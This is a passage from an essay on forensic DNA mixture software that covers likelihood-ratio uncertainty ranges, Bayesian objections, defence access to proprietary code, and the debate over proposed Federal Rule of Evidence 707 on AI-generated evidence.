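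Lund and Iyer propose arranging sets of assumptions from weak to strong, in what they call a lattice. For each set, the expert reports the lowest and highest likelihood ratios given by the models consistent with it. Weaker assumptions allow more models and therefore a wider range, so the ranges form an "uncertainty pyramid". Lund and Iyer illustrate the method with the refractive index of glass and with fingerprint comparison scores.

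The four-locus profile gives a simple pyramid:

| Assumptions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Nobody in a random sample of 100 people has the profile | at least 33, with 95% confidence |
| Alleles are independent within each group, and no frequency exceeds 10% | at least 6.25 million |
| The ordinary calculation is right to within a factor of ten | 160 million to 16 billion |
| The ordinary calculation is exact | 1.6 billion |

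Suppose a juror starts with odds of 1 to 100,000 that the suspect is the source. A likelihood ratio of 33 raises them to about 1 to 3,000, while a ratio of 6.25 million raises them to 62 to 1. The juror can see from these ratios, but not from a single figure of 1.6 billion, that the case depends on whether alleles are independent within groups and hardly at all on their exact frequencies.

When a range includes 1, which side the evidence supports depends on the assumptions. The range does not show how plausible each value is, so it gives a juror no reason to choose the middle. It also leaves out any risk missing from the models, such as a mislabelled tube. In 1992 the National Research Council wanted juries to hear the laboratory's error rate alongside the match probability. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 500 comparisons, the report of a match has a likelihood ratio of at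 most about 500, however rare the profile.

### The Bayesian reply and the cautious lower value

Many Bayesian statisticians object to putting a range around a likelihood ratio. Franco Taroni and colleagues argued in 2016 that the ratio already includes the expert's uncertainty. In the example of the missing allele, an expert may think drop-out rates of 10% and 50% equally likely. The expert averages the probability of the evidence over the two rates, separately for each hypothesis, and then divides:

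$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{(0.09 + 0.25)/2}{(0.0261 + 0.0525)/2} \approx 4.3.$$

On this view, a range around 4.3 would count the same uncertainty twice.

*A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"* (2018) argues that nobody expects jurors to accept an expert's ratio without question and that courts already examine its basis. It calls the ratio the most informative summary of the evidence and recommends presenting it with an explanation of how the expert obtained it.

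Averaging is the right way for one person to combine uncertainties if they can say how likely each possibility is. It does not help two experts who disagree about those probabilities. It can also hide conflicting results. An expert who thinks drop-out rates of 0% and 50% are equally likely gets a ratio of 4.0, even though a rate of 0% would exclude the suspect. A juror would want to know that, and the expert could include a range when explaining the ratio, so the two sides are closer than they seem.

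A common compromise is to report one deliberately low value. The National Research Council noted in 1996 that some experts analysed mixtures under several reasonable assumptions and used the most conservative result. STRmix can report a lower limit that allows for sampling error in the allele frequencies and random variation in its simulation. Such a limit is easy to explain and usually favours the defendant, but it covers only the uncertainties included in the calculation, not a wrong number of contributors or a poor model of stutter.

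A low likelihood ratio is not cautious for everyone, because if two defendants blame each other, understating the evidence against one helps to incriminate the other. In the California case, the lowest ratio, 1 in 16.7 million, was also the strongest claim that either program made.

### Which assumptions belong in the set

A range is useful only if it excludes assumptions that nobody can defend. If the drop-out rate may take any value, the missing allele gives a ratio between 0 and 5, and three such loci give a range from 0 to 125, whether the sample is well preserved or badly degraded. If validation data show that the rate is between 10% and 50%, the range for three loci is 41 to 108. A similar problem arises when all of the suspect's alleles appear. If allele frequencies may be as high as 100%, everyone could have the profile and the ratio could be as low as 1. Without limits on the assumptions,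 the defence could dismiss almost any match, including a correct one.

Even reasonable limits on each assumption can give a range too wide to be useful if every assumption can take its worst value at once, as in a box set. Ten settings that can each lower the ratio by a factor of ten could together lower it by a factor of ten billion. The expert should therefore exclude combinations that the data make implausible.

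The argument over peak thresholds suggests a way to decide which values of an assumption to try. Thompson favoured varying the threshold in casework. Critics replied that laboratories set the threshold by testing where they can tell real peaks from noise, so a lower one may only add bad data. They are right that the ratio a threshold produces cannot justify choosing it. But if validation supports two thresholds equally well, the expert has no good reason to report only one result.

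As with the choice of test groups, the two sides should fix the list before anyone sees the ratios. An expert might choose three defensible values for each of four settings, such as the threshold, the drop-out rate, $\theta$ and the number of contributors, and run all 81 combinations. Those values have to come from validation data. In Hillary's case the laboratory had not validated STRmix, so it had no data of its own to show which drop-in rates were defensible.

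## What courts and defence lawyers can test in practice

A defence team that wants to vary a program's test samples or assumptions needs a copy of the program it can run, relevant samples with known contributors, and an expert to do the work. It seldom controls any of these. The developer owns the program and decides who gets a licence, and the laboratory holds its validation samples and casework settings. For most defendants, the expert's fee comes out of a public defender's budget or requires a judge's approval.

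An expert can sort published test results into groups without running the program. But to change the assumptions, or to test the version and settings used in the case, the expert needs access to the program or to someone who has it and is willing to run it.

### Trade secrets and access orders

Developers usually object that their source code is a trade secret. In 2015 a California appeal court accepted this argument in the case of Martell Chubbs. It overturned an order to disclose TrueAllele's code because Chubbs had not shown that his defence needed it.

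In New Jersey v. Pickett (2021), by contrast, the appeal court held that the defence must get TrueAllele's code, along with records of testing, known bugs and changes, before the trial judge ruled on the program's reliability. A protective order would keep the material confidential. The court required this even though the developer had estimated that the program had about 170,000 lines of code, which would take one person eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour.

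The bug and test records may be more useful than the code for worst-case testing, because they can show which kinds of sample have caused trouble before. Measuring an error rate can take hundreds of runs, which require a working program, and an order to disclose code does not oblige anyone to supply one. A lawyer who wants to test the software should therefore ask for a working copy of the version used, the laboratory's settings and the electronic data from the case.

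Researchers outside the case face similar obstacles. Law professor Andrea Roth noted that research licences are expensive and that some owners refuse them to anyone outside law enforcement, according to minutes published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence.

For a 2024 study, Angela Jin and Niloufar Salehi interviewed 17 people from the American public-defence community about how they scrutinise facial recognition, gunshot detection and genotyping software. The participants struggled to find out how the software had been developed and used, and to find experts who could assess it. They also had to overcome judges' and jurors' uncritical views of it. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common each problem is, but they suggest that a defender who wins an order for access may still be unable to test the software.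 Since the same few programs appear in many cases, defenders' offices could save effort by sharing test samples and experts.

### What a judge has to decide

American judges screen scientific evidence before a jury hears it. Under the Frye standard, named after a 1923 case and still used in New York, the method must be generally accepted by the relevant scientists. Under the Daubert standard, from a 1993 Supreme Court decision, the judge asks whether the method is reliable. The factors include testing, peer review, the method's error rate, the standards that control its use, and general acceptance. Federal courts and most states use Daubert or something close to it.

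Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets four requirements for expert testimony. The testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since a 2023 amendment, the rule has explicitly required the party offering the testimony to show that it more likely than not meets all four.

Results from relevant test groups fit the Daubert standard well because they give an error rate for samples like the one in the case. They fit the Frye standard less well because scientists may generally accept a program that nobody has tested on such samples. General acceptance does not always settle admissibility, though, as the exclusion of STRmix's result in the Hillary case shows.

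Read literally, "more likely than not" requires less evidence than the 95% confidence used earlier. Showing that an error rate is below 1% takes 299 error-free tests at 95% confidence but only 69 at 50%. Judges don't calculate reliability this way, but an expert who quotes an upper bound on an error rate should state the confidence level.

A judge can sometimes test a program by running it a few times. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York trust dispute described by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, an expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check a damages calculation. The court entered the same prompt into Copilot more than once and got a different figure each time. Showing that a program is reliable takes many more runs than the few needed to refute a claim of consistency.

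### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, so it may not apply when a police officer who merely ran a program presents its result. Proposed Rule 707 is meant to close this gap. The version the committee published in August 2025 applied Rule 702's four requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a witness would count as expert testimony. It exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

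Comments closed on 16 February 2026. Of the 59 that addressed the rule, three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The committee met on 7 May and chose a revised draft, but did not publish it for further comment. Its chair told the parent committee, which met in June, that technologists and lawyers should first examine the draft at an autumn meeting (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

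The revised draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence and requires reasonable notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain to the court how the system reliably produced its result, but in exceptional circumstances the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported in August that the autumn conference was still planned and that the American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's effort to write AI rules. The rule is unlikely to take effect before December 2029 even if the committee revives it, because the earlier target of December 2028 assumed publication in 2026.

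Rule 707 would rarely govern evidence from DNA mixtures, because an analyst normally presents the result as an expert and Rule 702 then applies. It would matter more for facial recognition, or for software that infers relationships from the contents of a phone. The revised draft might not cover genotyping programs at all. It defines artificial intelligence as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and a likelihood ratio is arguably none of these. The Justice Department says the DNA software under discussion does not use machine learning. Roth agreed about two of the programs, but argued that their complex output still needs regulation.

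### Validation in similar circumstances

The draft's explanatory note could still influence how judges apply Rule 702. Under the note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system "in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand". As with a distribution family, the relevant results are those from populations that resemble the case, not an overall average. A study of well-preserved two-person mixtures should not be enough to support results from a degraded four-person mixture with 150 picograms of DNA, however low the study's error rate.

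But the note does not specify who decides which features matter, how many groups to check or what error rate is acceptable. A laboratory could point to its results on four-person mixtures with plenty of DNA, and a judge might find them similar enough. Under robust adversarial testing, the defence could add a group of mixtures with little DNA and a group of degraded mixtures, and the program would have to pass on each group.

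Under the draft rule, the party offering the evidence has to show that it is reliable. If nobody has tested the program on anything like the sample, that party should usually fail to do so, just as the check in robust adversarial testing fails when a group is too small.

The note also says that courts should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, but that validation studies showing a low error rate can justify admitting it. In an article quoted by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney support testing with a question from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Would you rather trust an experimental aircraft that has never flown but has a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has completed 100 flights safely? Most people would choose the second. However, 100 safe flights only show, with 95%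 confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3% in similar conditions.

### Is there a gap to fill?

Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, testified that police witnesses and record keepers already present results from analytical tools they cannot explain. She argued that the existing rules leave a gap because Rule 702 applies only when an expert testifies, and the authentication rules have a low standard of proof and do not establish reliability. Rule 403, which lets judges exclude unfairly prejudicial evidence, assumes that the evidence is otherwise admissible.

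The Justice Department replied that judges can already refuse lay testimony on specialised subjects and control how the parties present evidence. It said that supporters had cited only a handful of cases and had not shown that a new rule was needed. It also considered the proposal paradoxical, because Rule 702 applies if a result needs an expert, and Rule 707 would not apply if it doesn't.

Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, sided with Owens. He cited appeal court decisions holding that judges may not use Rule 403 to exclude evidence because they find it unreliable. He had also found 25 kinds of action that courts took under their power to control the presentation of evidence, and none involved excluding unreliable evidence. Capra and Owens have the better argument about the text of the rules. The department's paradox assumes that courts will always require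 an expert when a result needs one, which Owens disputes. It is less clear how often courts admit such evidence, because the debate relied on examples instead of a systematic count.

### Objections to the drafting and to the testing

Many of the department's other objections are about the published rule's wording or procedure, and the revised draft addresses some of these. Other objections would apply to almost any demand for outside testing.

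| Justice Department's objection | Concerns | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|
| "Machine-generated evidence" could cover security video, door logs and copied phone data | drafting | covers "artificial intelligence" instead |
| The exception for "simple scientific instruments" is unclear | drafting | drops the exception |
| The rule has no procedure for notifying the other side | drafting | requires reasonable notice |
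| A party may be unable to produce a vendor's training data | testing | still asks whether the training data are representative |
| Validation by outsiders is unworkable in forensic science | testing | still asks whether independent evaluators have access |
| One lost ruling could follow a tool into later cases | testing | no specific safeguard |

Training data is difficult to obtain, which is a reason to test the program's output. An expert can measure errors on relevant samples without seeing the training data, but should check that the developer did not train the program on those samples. The department says there are many ways to validate a result without examining a machine's internal processes.

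Its objection to outside validation is more serious. The department argues that validation is specific to each laboratory's environment, instruments, staff and intended use, and that a laboratory cannot outsource it. The first point is right, because a university's results on its own equipment do not show how well a police laboratory performs.

But this is a reason to include the laboratory's equipment and settings in the distribution family, not to exclude outsiders. An independent expert could run the program with the laboratory's settings and validation files. If the vendor refused a licence, the laboratory could run files that the defence chose, ideally without its analysts knowing the right answers. Either approach would take time, and the laboratory might have to prepare new mixtures if too few of its existing ones resembled the case.

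The committee has already argued over access. In November 2025 Roth proposed that judges consider whether independent researchers had validated a system and could obtain licences. The department's representative objected that this would put "a thumb on the scale" against the government's proprietary software. The revised note keeps access as a factor but does not require it. This is a reasonable compromise for a general rule, but a defendant who cannot run the program still cannot carry out a new test.

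The department also fears that Rule 707 hearings would judge a whole tool instead of its use in one case. A crime laboratory could win repeatedly, lose once, and then have that loss used against it in every later case. Testing on relevant groups reduces this risk because it produces narrower findings. A program's failure on degraded five-person mixtures is no reason to exclude its result for a clear two-person sample, and a prosecutor who wins on the two-person sample cannot rely on that ruling for the five-person mixtures.

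If the judge admits the software's output, test results can still help the defence by giving jurors a reason to be cautious about it. Furman notes that the opposing party may be able to present reports, data and expert testimony to undermine the output.

### Bills and state law

The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, which Representative Mark Takano introduced in 2019, 2021 and 2024, would have gone much further than Rule 707. It would have given defendants a working copy and the source code of the version used in their case, abolished the trade-secret privilege in federal criminal cases, and had the National Institute of Standards and Technology set testing standards. The 2024 bill lapsed without a vote when that Congress ended in January 2025. In May 2026 the committee's counsel reported that no pending bill would directly affect the rules of evidence, according to the minutes attached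 to Furman's report.

Idaho passed a narrower law in 2019. It covers algorithms that estimate whether a defendant will miss court or reoffend before trial, and it bars their makers and users from claiming trade secrecy to block disclosure in a criminal case. The law does not cover DNA software, but other legislatures could apply the same rule to it.
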